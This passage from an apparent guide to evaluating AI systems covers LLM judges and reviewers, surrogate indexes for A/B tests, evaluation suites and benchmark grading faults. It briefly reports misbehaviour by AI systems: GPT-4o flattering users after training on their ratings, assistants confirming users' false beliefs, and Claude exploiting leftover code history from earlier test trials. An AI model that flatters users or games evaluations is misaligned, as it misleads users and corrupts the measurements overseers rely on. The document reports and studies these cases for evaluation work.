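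The quality of review didn't improve. Zhong and colleagues looked for six warning signs, such as a change of more than 500 lines, a missing description or one reviewer handling at least half of an author's changes. Before the projects used AI reviewers, 81% to 84% of pull requests had at least one sign. In the last period the share was 2 to 4 percentage points higher, but the increase was statistically significant only in the projects that had relied heavily on the simpler reviewers.

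This is weak evidence that AI reviewers make code worse. Most of the difference between human and AI reviews came from one sign, that the same reviewer handled many of an author's changes. A project that runs the same AI reviewer on everything will almost automatically show this sign, however good the reviewer is. The study also didn't assign projects to AI review at random. It supports the claim that reviews got faster without getting better on these measures, but it didn't count bugs, so it doesn't show how many got through.

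More worryingly, when an agent started the review, it usually summarised the change, and a person then replied with a single short comment. After one such summary of a bug fix, the human reviewer wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project merged the fix. The reviewer may have relied mostly on the agent's summary.

A team can test an AI reviewer, like any other judge, by taking past changes that turned out to contain bugs, planting faults in some others, and counting how many of these the reviewer finds. It should also count false alarms on changes that have caused no trouble, because developers will soon ignore a reviewer that flags everything. The bugs should be recent enough that their fixes can't be in the model's training data. As with writing tests, it seems wise to review code with a different model from the one that wrote it.

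### Better judges and shared mistakes

Norman and colleagues' results suggest that stronger models will make better judges. On cases where the correct verdict was known, kappa rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the correct verdict 96% of the time. Stronger models have come out since.

But combining several strong judges gains surprisingly little. Kohli had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate to each other, on questions that 100 people had each answered. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\phi$, then $k$ judges are worth about

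$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\phi}$$

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions in one dataset, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points. (Kohli identified the best judge from the same answers, which flatters it a little. A team would need its own calibration set to know which judge to choose.)

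Even judges that work in different ways tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the 84 verdicts on which Jev was most confidently wrong about graded qualities such as fluency. Three language models repeated Jev's mistake 96% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated it 95% of the time. As a result, sending Jev's uncertain cases to a language model saved money but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points.

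Some of these shared mistakes may be reasonable disagreements with people. Among the cases for which Rao and Callison-Burch had several human ratings, most of Jev's confident errors were on those where the raters disagreed with each other. Kim and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way because their questions had known answers, but the models they tested are now old.

A judge can improve even as its errors become more like the system's, because it may make fewer of them. Suppose a judge accepts an answer only when it would give the same one. If an old judge is wrong on half of the questions that the system gets wrong, and half of those wrong answers match the system's, it accepts 25% of the system's wrong answers. If a newer judge is wrong on only 30% of those questions, but 70% of its wrong answers match, it accepts 21%.

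This improvement could also disappear when the system is upgraded. The upgraded system's remaining mistakes will be on harder questions, where the new judge is also more likely to be wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that judges rejected fewer wrong answers from stronger models. A team therefore needs to measure the judge's specificity again on the new system's outputs, even if the judge hasn't changed.

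If a team can pay for only one improvement, replacing a weak judge with a strong one will usually help more than adding several similar judges. After that, adding a check that uses a different source of information makes more sense than adding another similar judge. For a refund reply, a few lines of code can compare the promised amount with the order record. The code won't repeat the judge's misreading of the policy unless someone has written the same misreading into it.

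## Using early signals when the real outcome comes late

Once people start using an output, their reactions give the team new evidence about it. Suppose the online shop is testing a new version of the system that drafts its refund replies, and wants customers who receive those replies to buy again within six months. Waiting six months to decide on each new version would be impractical, but within a week the shop can see how heavily its staff edited the drafts, how customers rated the replies and how many customers reopened their tickets. It then has to work out how well these early signals predict later purchases.

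### What each signal misses

| Early signal | What it may show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Staff edit a draft | The draft needed work | Mistakes that staff overlooked, and drafts they sent unread |
| Customers rate a reply | They liked it at the time | Customers who don't rate, and problems that appear later |
| Customers reopen a ticket | The reply didn't solve the problem | Customers who gave up and left |
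| Someone merges a pull request | At least one person accepted the code | Whether anyone else looked at it, and whether it works |
| Someone reverts a pull request | The change caused trouble | Faults that people repaired in another way or haven't found |

Bad early signals are usually more informative than good ones. A reopened ticket is fairly clear evidence that the reply failed, but a ticket can stay closed because the customer was satisfied or because they went to another shop. Edits are more useful if the shop separates corrections of fact, such as a wrong amount, from changes of tone.

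Ratings have the same asymmetry. OpenAI writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret. Before OpenAI released the version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much, it had begun to train the model partly on their ratings, and it thinks this probably made the flattery worse. Its trial before the release also looked at ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn good ratings will tend to get them, so ratings had become a poor way to judge the training's effects.

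People can also be satisfied at first and change their minds later. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, describes users who sent AI-drafted messages in their relationships and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". If asked before sending the drafts, they might well have rated them highly. Other users acted on false beliefs that the AI system had confirmed, for example by ending a relationship, and most of them kept those beliefs. A second rating a few weeks later would catch some of the regret, but it would miss cases where people never realise that anything went wrong.

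### What a merge measures

A merge is often the first sign that someone has accepted an AI system's code, so researchers use merges to compare models. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) does this using an unusual interruption in access to a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, a US export control directive cut off access to it for 19 days, and most of its users went back to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Developers normally choose their own models and may save the best one for the hardest tasks, but here the same people lost a model and got it back for reasons unrelated to their work.

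Hua compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 throughout. With access to Fable 5, the share of pull requests that developers merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 4.3. Among 1,208 developers who switched models during five ordinary upgrades, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 0.2.

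These results could mean that the better models made little difference, or that merges don't record the difference. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, Hua found that authors had merged 95% themselves and that 90% had no approval from anyone else. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. So a merge here mostly shows that the author was satisfied, which is much weaker evidence than a merge by a maintainer who didn't write the code.

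The merge rate also had little room to rise. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users were already merging 92.7% of their pull requests within a week. If the new model had led them to merge half of the rest in that time, the rate would have risen by less than 4 points, which is inside Hua's interval.

Hua also tried measures with more room to change. After the upgrades, the share of pull requests merged within an hour stayed at about three-quarters. The number merged per week rose by 2.4%, and the share with a failed automated check rose by 0.3 percentage points, but both changes could easily be chance. These results make a large, hidden improvement less likely, but none of these measures would show that developers saved time or that the code caused less trouble later. Hua suspects that people mostly give AI agents tasks that the older model could already do. Former users of Fable 5 also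 named it in only 27% of their pull requests after it returned, which dilutes any effect it had.

Reverts were too rare to be a useful signal. Developers reverted 17 of 5,878 merged pull requests (0.3%) within 30 days, and the rate was the same for both models. Hua also couldn't see repairs made without a revert. The stable revert rate at the company that He and colleagues studied has the same weakness.

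The study also shows that ranking models by raw merge rates would be misleading. On seven Wednesdays in July and August, developers merged 91.7% of the pull requests that named Opus 4.8 and 89.2% of those that named Fable 5. When Hua compared only pull requests by the same developer in the same project, Opus 4.8's lead shrank from 2.6 points to 0.9, which could easily be chance. Much of the gap came from differences between the people who used each model.

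### A/B tests

An *A/B test* removes such differences by letting chance decide who gets which version. The shop could assign 5,000 customers at random to the old version of its system and 5,000 to the new one, then ask each of them whether the reply solved their problem. Suppose 60% say yes with the old version and 64% with the new one. With shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ and $n$ customers in each group, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about

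$$2\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n}+\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

This comes to 1.9 points, so the new version has raised the early signal by 4 points, give or take 2. The shop should assign each customer, rather than each reply, to one version. If the same customer gets replies from both versions, nobody can tell which version influenced what the customer bought six months later.

Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't make the outcome arrive sooner. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities discussed this problem. The platforms typically run A/B tests for three days to three months but care about results over quarters or years. Everyone agreed that most tests can't feasibly run that long, so companies run short tests and extrapolate.

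The size of an effect often changes over time. When Pinterest added notification badges, daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. Effects can also grow. In an experiment at the music service Pandora, the effect of playing more adverts could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

### Predicting the late outcome

To turn a 4-point rise in satisfied customers into a forecast of later purchases, the shop needs to know how the two have gone together in the past. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out a general method. It uses two sets of data. One comes from the experiment, which has the early signals but not yet the outcome. The other is historical and has both. For a person with early signals $s$ and background characteristics $x$, the *surrogate index* is the average late outcome $Y$ among similar people in the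 historical data:

$$\mu(s,x) = E[\,Y \mid S=s,\ X=x\,]$$

The team calculates this index for everyone in the experiment and compares the averages of the two groups.

Suppose 75% of past customers who said their problem was solved bought again within six months, compared with 25% of those who said it wasn't. The predicted share who buy again is 0.60 × 75% + 0.40 × 25%, or 55%, with the old version and 0.64 × 75% + 0.36 × 25%, or 57%, with the new one, a gain of 2 percentage points. If there are several signals and the relation is linear, the team multiplies the effect on each signal by that signal's weight in the historical data and adds up the results. This avoids arguments about whether fast replies matter more than good ratings.

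The prediction is right on average if three assumptions hold. First, the comparison between the groups must be fair, which random assignment ensures. Second, the change must affect the late outcome only through the measured signals, so that customers with the same signals are equally likely to return whichever version they got. Third, the relation between signals and outcome in the historical data must also hold for the people in the experiment. Athey and colleagues call the last two assumptions *surrogacy* and *comparability*. They prove that the experimental and historical data can't show whether these assumptions are true, because nobody has yet observed the outcome for people in the experiment.

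They could fail at the shop. The new version might please customers by promising refunds that the policy forbids. Customers would say their problem is solved, and a week later the shop would refuse to pay. The reply would then affect their loyalty in a way that the rating doesn't capture. The old relation between ratings and loyalty might also no longer hold if the historical ratings came from customers who had dealt with human staff.

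Using several signals makes the assumptions more plausible. In an example from Athey and colleagues, people who clicked on informative adverts in the past often bought the product, but a clickbait advert gets clicks from people with no interest in the product. Also measuring how long visitors stay on the website would reduce the error from relying on clicks alone. Similarly, the shop could also track whether the promised refund arrived within ten days.

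In *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, Hung and Chen (2026) show how extra measurements can also correct for some hidden causes that influence both the signals and the outcome. In a study of job training, for example, earlier test scores can partly stand in for ability. Their method still assumes that the change affects the outcome only through the signals.

### How well the predictions have worked

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme in California, where researchers had tracked employment for nine years. They hid the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them using the relation between early and late employment at three other sites. With only the first six quarters of data, they came close to the programme's true long-term effect on employment.

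The standard error was also 35% smaller than if they had waited nine years and measured the outcome directly. It was smaller because the index leaves out the variation in later employment that the early signals don't explain. Under the assumptions, that variation is only noise, but if the assumptions are wrong, the estimate will be precise and biased. Sigerson and colleagues warn that people lose trust in an index when a confident prediction turns out to be false.

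*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data at Netflix with results measured after 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But the predictions identified only 65% of the changes that the later results would have justified launching. *PROXIMA* (2026), a paper on auditing early signals, reports the study's precision as 79%, so about a fifth of the changes launched on the early data wouldn't have qualified on the later data.

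These figures are consistent because few changes deserved launching. Disagreements occurred in only 5% of cases, even though the predictions missed 35% of the good changes and let in some bad ones, so at most about a tenth of the changes can have been good. Never launching anything would have been right at least 90% of the time. The 95% agreement is therefore less impressive than it sounds, although the predictions were clearly useful.

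Netflix's index was also very simple, since it used early values of the same measure it was trying to predict. Workshop participants said this approach is often hard to beat. They were wary of complicated indexes, partly because managers want to know why a number has moved. The simple approach works badly when the product is new or when the outcome is a rare event, such as booking a holiday. A shop whose customers buy twice a year would therefore need other signals.

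### When the signal improves and the outcome gets worse

A change can improve an early signal and make the late outcome worse, even though the two have always risen and fallen together. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, explain it with a streaming service. People with a lot of free time watch more and are also less likely to cancel. Suppose half of the subscribers have plenty of free time and half have little, and a change to the recommendations has these effects:

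| Subscribers | Weekly viewing before | After | Stay subscribed before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of free time | 10 hours | 12 hours | 99% | 99% |
| Little free time | 3 hours | 2.5 hours | 70% | 64% |
| Average | 6.5 hours | 7.25 hours | 84.5% | 81.5% |

In the old data, each extra hour of viewing goes with about 4 more points of retention, so the company would predict a gain of roughly 3 points, but retention falls by 3. The extra viewing comes from people who would have stayed anyway, while the people who were likely to leave watch less. If the company can tell the two groups apart, it should predict retention separately for each. *PROXIMA* looks for groups of users in which an early signal is unreliable.

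Most participants in the workshop thought such reversals are rare. Researchers at Microsoft, for example, looked for an experiment in which a statistically significant effect had changed direction and couldn't find one. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence, because few companies run long experiments, and usually only for important changes.

The exceptions they list include pricing, aggressive attempts to make money from game players, and changes in content quality. Facebook once gave a random group of users weaker filters for demoting clickbait and similar material. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

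In one test, Bing's engineers deliberately made search results worse. Users put more effort into rewording their searches, but gradually came back less often. Someone who counted searches as a sign of interest might have thought the change was a success. Long conversations with an AI system could mislead in the same way, since people may ask follow-up questions when the first answer was useless. A new version of an AI system often changes the quality of its answers, so these exceptions may be a better guide to AI releases than the reassuring general rule.

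Relying on a signal can also weaken it. One participant described a company that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer means that people are choosing to come back.

The streaming company can partly solve this problem with past A/B tests. It can check whether the changes that raised viewing also raised retention, rather than whether people who watch more also stay longer. Each test showed its change to a random group of users, so differences in free time can't explain the pattern.

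Most changes have tiny effects, so chance differences between the groups can distort the calculation. If one group happens to contain a few more enthusiasts, its viewing and retention will both look better even if the change did nothing. Across hundreds of tests, these differences produce a convincing but false relation between viewing and retention. The company can remove it by randomly splitting each test into two halves, then measuring the effect on viewing in one half and the effect on retention in the other.

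A team can also check which rule would have led to the best decisions in past experiments, without relying on theory. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix tested a new early measure on 123 past A/B tests before adopting it. All the tests were of the kind of product improvement that Netflix would later use the measure to judge. This matters because most of the workshop's participants said that an index built from one type of change can be very misleading for another.

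### Checking the prediction against real outcomes

A small sample of real outcomes can show that a prediction is wrong. Suppose the shop had piloted both versions with 2,000 customers each, starting six months before the A/B test, and now knows how many bought again. Customers on the old version bought again about as often as their ratings predicted. Those on the new version bought again 3 points less often than predicted. As with a model judge's scores, the team can correct each prediction by adding the average gap (actual minus predicted).

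| | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who say the reply solved their problem | 60% | 64% | +4 |
| Predicted to buy again | 55% | 57% | +2 |
| Actual minus predicted, in the pilot | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Corrected | 55% | 54% | −1 |

The shop was about to release the new version because of a predicted 2-point gain, but the best estimate is now a 1-point loss.

The pilot needs both groups. If the economy had weakened and both versions had fallen 3 points short of the predictions for them, the new version would still be 2 points ahead.

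The sample also has to be large enough. Whether one customer buys again is largely unpredictable, so with 200 customers on each version, the average shortfall for each would be uncertain by about 6 points either way. With 2,000, it is uncertain by about 2. When all the sources of error are combined, the interval for the corrected difference runs from about −4 to just under +2 points. The shop can't be sure that the new version drives customers away, but it no longer has good evidence for the gain it expected. The pilot's purchase data alone would have given an interval almost as narrow, because ratings explain only about a quarter of the variation in who comes back.

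Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, apply this method to AI systems, using a cheap model's scores as the early signal. They collected answers to 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts from five systems. Three used Llama 3.3 70B, two of them identical except for the random seed and one with a different system prompt. The fourth used a larger Llama model, and the fifth was told to give poor, confusing answers. GPT-4.1-nano scored every answer, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the labels used as ground truth.

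The researchers used a small share of GPT-5's labels to learn how the cheap scores relate to those labels, accounting for answer length. With all the prompts and labels for 5% of the answers, the method ranked 99% of pairs of systems correctly. It cost $4.05, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 label everything. Averaged over smaller samples and other shares of labels, it ranked 94% of pairs correctly, compared with 91% for the raw cheap scores.

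The gain in ranking accuracy is therefore modest, and the task was fairly easy. Five systems make only ten pairs, and four of those include the deliberately bad system. A method that recognised only that system and guessed the other six pairs would get 70% right on average. The uncertainty estimates improved much more. The 95% intervals around the raw scores never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time.

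Landesberg and Narayan also test whether the relation between cheap scores and labels they learned from one system holds for the others. They average the gap between labels and predictions on a small sample from each system, and recommend using 50 to 200 labels. Three systems passed. For the unhelpful one, the predictions were too high by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the method flagged it and did not report an absolute score. A system can also pass because its errors cancel out, for instance if the predictions are too high for long answers and too low for short ones.

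The paper presents the method as a way to aim at long-run results such as user satisfaction, but the experiment didn't measure any. It used GPT-5's labels instead, which are another model's opinion and were available immediately. The experiment shows that a cheap judge can stand in for an expensive one when someone audits it, but not that either can predict whether users will still be satisfied in six months. To find that out, a team has to wait for some real outcomes, for example by keeping a small random group of users on the old version for several months. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long experiment, and that even a few are very valuable.

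### When only accepted outputs have outcomes

Early signals suffer from the selective labels problem too, since customers can react only to replies that the shop sends.

This can make a good criterion look useless. Suppose the shop sends only drafts that score at least 8 out of 10 for clarity. Clarity will hardly vary among the replies customers see, so it will seem to have little to do with whether customers come back. An analyst might then suggest dropping the criterion, and the shop would start sending the confusing drafts it had been holding back. Any index built from these records would also be unreliable for those drafts, because the records include nothing like them.

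Whole releases have the same problem. Companies usually stop a test early if a change does obvious damage, so they have more long-run data on changes that looked good than on ones that looked bad. Sigerson and colleagues point out that relying on such data assumes early signals predict losses as accurately as gains. OpenAI sensibly began to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but as a result nobody will know whether users would eventually have tired of it.

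The best remedy is to accept a few rejected outputs at random. Out of 1,000 outputs, the earlier check accepts 665 right ones and 60 wrong ones, and rejects the other 275. Suppose the team accepts a random fifth of those 275, or 55, and 7 turn out to be right. Each sampled output represents five, so about 35 of the rejected outputs were right and 240 were wrong. The check's estimated sensitivity is then 665/700, or 95%, and its estimated specificity is 240/300, or 80%. Because the sample is small, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 92% to 99%.

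The team must choose these rejected drafts at random and record the probability it used. If staff pick the ones that look best to them, the team will learn little about the rest. The probability can be lower for riskier drafts, as long as the team weights the results to correct for the difference.

Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, used randomness in this way at *The Boston Globe*. The newspaper wanted to know which digital subscribers should get a discount to discourage them from cancelling. In a first experiment with about 45,000 subscribers, the researchers predicted long-term revenue from six months of payments and reading habits, and used the predictions to decide who should get the offer. When the real revenue figures came in, decisions based on them would have performed about as well. (Yang and colleagues say they can rule out large losses from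 using predictions, while Sigerson and colleagues note that the comparison had little statistical power.)

In a second experiment, with about 95,000 subscribers and six kinds of offer, the researchers mostly used the predictions to choose offers but assigned some at random. This let the newspaper see how people responded to offers with less promising predictions, and update its choices if subscribers' behaviour changed. The researchers estimate that the two experiments together were worth $4–5 million in revenue over three years.

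A discount that goes to the wrong subscriber does little harm, but some rejected outputs are too dangerous to release just to learn from them. Code that might delete customers' orders can run on a copy of the data, which shows its effects without risking the real orders. When a refund reply might break the law, the shop can have experts grade a random sample of the rejected drafts without sending them. It should record those grades as expert opinion, separate from what customers did, because the experts may make the same mistakes as the check.

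## Putting the checks together and deciding what to release

Tests, model judges, experts and early signals miss different faults, so most teams need several of them. A team must also apply its checks the same way whenever the system changes, or it can't tell whether a new version is better. Teams do this with an *evaluation suite*, a maintained collection of tasks, each with one or more *graders* that score the result. Suppose the online shop now wants an AI agent to handle refund requests on its own, from reading the customer's message to paying the refund.

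### Building the suite

The first tasks should come from past failures. The shop can find the 20 to 50 tasks that Anthropic recommends in the complaints it has received, its list of known bugs and the cases staff already try by hand before a release. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026), which relies heavily on Anthropic's guide but also draws on other practitioners, calls waiting to start until the system is "ready" one of the most common mistakes. A team that waits has to work out from a live system what success was supposed to mean.

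Each task needs a *reference solution*, a known correct result that passes every grader. If a customer's kettle broke after 12 days, this might be a refund of £42.50 in the payment system and a message telling the customer about it. If the reference solution fails, the task or a grader is faulty. Anthropic says that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. To decide whether the task or the agent is at fault, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) checks whether the agent could have found everything it needed in the instructions, the files or standard knowledge of the field. If the agent had to guess what the tests required, the task is faulty, even if the agent also made other mistakes.

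The suite should include cases where the agent should act and cases where it shouldn't. If every task ends in a refund, an agent that refunds everybody gets a perfect score. When Anthropic faced this problem with web search in Claude, its tests had to cover questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes.

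Every trial has to start from a clean environment, with the same orders and balances. If an earlier trial has already refunded the kettle, the next one may fail even if the agent does nothing wrong. Data left over from earlier trials can also help an agent. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes from previous trials.

The team can then add graders, starting with the cheapest. A few lines of code can confirm that the payment system contains a refund of £42.50, which is better evidence than the agent's own statement that it has paid. A model judge can assess whether the reply explains the decision clearly, and experts can grade a sample to measure the judge's errors. Anthropic advises grading the result rather than the exact steps, because agents often find valid routes that nobody expected. (Some steps are requirements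 in themselves, such as confirming the customer's identity before paying.)

Finally, somebody has to read the transcripts, the full records of what the agent wrote and did. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that pass-or-fail scores can hide shortcuts and dangerous actions. For example, an agent that paid the wrong customer, noticed the mistake and reversed the payment could still finish with the correct balances.

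Someone also needs to own the suite, because tasks go out of date. A task that the agent passes every time can't show further improvement, but it can still show that a later version has got worse. Anthropic moves such tasks into a separate regression suite, where the pass rate should stay close to 100%. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that tests agents on command-line work, removed eight tasks and fixed 19. Under its current version numbering, a change in the first number means that users must run the agents again, a change in the second means that they can regrade saved results, and a change in the third means that the old scores still hold. The shop could use the same system, rerunning the agent when its tools change and just regrading saved results when a grader changes.

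### When a faulty pipeline looks like a weak system

CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of published scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5's score on the benchmark rose from 42% to 95% without any change to the model. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the maintainers' account from December 2025, explains the 53-point increase.

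The setup accounted for 36 of them. The maintainers had used their own *scaffold*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task. When they replaced it with Anthropic's Claude Code, the score rose to 78%. Correcting the grading of eight tasks and dropping one whose data was no longer online raised it to 95%. Some of the grading faults occurred because the maintainers had sensibly run each task three times to see how much the right answer varied, but when all three runs agreed exactly, the grader allowed no variation, even from rounding.

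The old scaffold also ranked the models in the wrong order for anyone planning to use Claude Code. The older Opus 4.1 beat Opus 4.5 with the old scaffold, scoring 51%, but scored only 42% with Claude Code, according to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard. Opus 4.5's 95% isn't comparable with the other models' scores, because the leaderboard gives a hand-corrected score only for Opus 4.5.

Nobody noticed the grading faults when the best agents scored about 20%, because those agents rarely got far enough to be marked down unfairly. A suite that worked well for last year's system may therefore need inspecting again when a much better system arrives.

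Wrongful failures are fairly common elsewhere. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 recorded failures by agents that operate websites and desktop programs. They judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of cases the grader had rejected acceptable work, and in 4.7% the task was broken. They looked only at failures, so they couldn't find bad work that had passed, and correcting the mistakes they found could only raise the scores. A team should therefore read some successful transcripts too.

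Sometimes the grader doesn't run at all. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined a customer-service test hosted on the same website as CORE-Bench. A general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points on tasks involving an airline's database. The general agent often ended its conversations in a way that didn't trigger grading, so the grader scored only 51% of them, and the software recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded them all, the agent's score rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared.

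Most of this gain came from tasks that an agent could pass by leaving the database unchanged. On tasks that required a change, the general agent improved only from 28% to 33%. The correction is fair because the specialised agent had benefited from the same lenient rule, but it doesn't show that the general agent solved many more problems. Liu recommends publishing, next to every score, the share of trials that reached the grader. With a label such as "30% correct, 51% graded", readers would have seen the problem immediately.

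A model's score also depends on the computer that runs the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the same model scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with unlimited memory and processing power than with strict limits. Up to about three times the recommended amount, extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, they let the agent solve problems in ways the limits had ruled out, which made the test easier. Anthropic suggests treating leads of less than 3 points with scepticism unless the setups match.

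A faulty test suite can still rank systems correctly if its faults affect them all equally. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but barely changed their order. Such defects matter less for choosing between agents than for deciding whether one is good enough to release, because the release decision depends on the score itself.

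### Repeated trials

An agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. If it succeeds in 75% of trials, the chance that it succeeds three times in a row is $0.75^3$, or 42%. Evaluators write the chance that all $k$ trials succeed as pass^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds as pass@k. With three trials, pass@k is $1-0.25^3$, or 98%. Pass@k is relevant to a programmer who can generate three solutions and reliably tell which one works. Pass^k is more relevant to the refund agent, because a shop can't choose among several refunds after sending them.

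The 42% is calculated as if every task were equally hard. If the agent always passed three-quarters of the tasks and always failed the others, it would also average 75%, but it would pass 75% of tasks three times in a row. Real agents fall between these two cases. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same coding agent five times on each of 32 test scenarios. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

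Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this on a much larger scale, with 60,000 attempts at the problems in SWE-bench Verified. One agent solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt and solved 15.5% consistently over five attempts. If every problem had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been only 0.5%. A team should therefore calculate pass^k separately for each task and then average. For a task with $c$ successes in $m$ trials, the estimate is

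$$\binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{m}{k}$$

With seven successes in ten trials, the estimated chance of three successes in a row is 35/120, or 29%. El Filali and Bedar cube the 70%, which gives 34%. Cubing overestimates the chance on average because the measured 70% is uncertain.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each setup ten times, and its best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even averaged over 500 problems. Turning off the deliberate randomness in how a model chooses its words didn't remove the variation. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The two runs then searched different places, and only the second solved the problem.

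Detecting a 2-point improvement on this benchmark took about nine full runs of each system, and a 1-point improvement about 36. The study used open models that are now well behind the best, so these numbers may not hold for current agents. Small differences between runs also have more time to grow on longer tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on a task in one run and 0.10 in another.

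### How many tasks are enough

Repeated runs measure how well the agent does on the tasks in the suite. Those tasks are only a sample of what customers might request next month, so the shop also has to allow for sampling error. If the agent passes 80% of 50 tasks, the formula used earlier for expert labels gives a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 points. That formula works poorly for small samples and extreme scores. If the agent passed all 50 tasks, the formula would give a margin of zero, even though the agent could still fail on other requests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such approximations for suites of fewer than a few hundred tasks. The *Wilson interval*, which statistical software can calculate, works better. It runs from 67% to 89% for 40 passes out of 50, and from 93% to 100% for 50 out of 50.

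Rerunning the same tasks reduces the margin of error less than adding new ones. Suppose the agent always passes half of the possible tasks and passes the other half 60% of the time, for an average of 80%. Running 50 tasks once each gives a margin of 11 points. Running them three times each reduces it to 8, while running 150 different tasks once each reduces it to 6.5. If writing tasks is expensive and running them is cheap, rerunning tasks may still be the better use of money.

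Comparing two systems takes more tasks than many teams expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, each system needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,\big[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\big]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

tasks. For 80% and 85%, this comes to about 900 tasks per system. A suite of 50 tasks can reveal that a change has ruined the agent, but it can't reliably detect an improvement of 5 points.

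The figure of 900 assumes that the two systems do different tasks. Running both on the same tasks removes differences in difficulty from the comparison, which is one reason *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends it. Only the tasks that one system passes and the other fails help to tell them apart. If the new version fixes 8% of tasks and breaks 3%, the difference is still 5 points, but about 340 tasks are enough. Many published results lack error bars. In a count that Arawjo cites, only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

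A team can save money by stopping a test as soon as the answer is clear, as *AgentAssay* (2026) does when checking for regressions. This requires a statistical test designed for early stopping. Someone who applies an ordinary test after every ten tasks and stops at the first good result will often see an improvement that isn't there.

Even if the agent passes all 100 trials, its failure rate could be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three for random software tests. If the shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month, that could mean 300 failures a month. Showing that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 requests would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, on requests like those customers send.

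### Two checks in a row

The shop's programmers face a similar decision about code. Suppose AI agents write 1,000 changes to the shop's website, and 800 of them are right. Of these, 98% pass the tests, as do 30% of the wrong changes. A model judge then reviews the changes that passed, and the shop accepts only those the judge also approves. The judge approves 90% of the right changes it reviews.

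| | Right changes | Wrong changes | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| After the tests | 784 | 60 | 7.1% |
| After a judge that misses 30% of the remaining errors | 706 | 18 | 2.5% |
| After a judge that misses 70% of the remaining errors | 706 | 42 | 5.6% |

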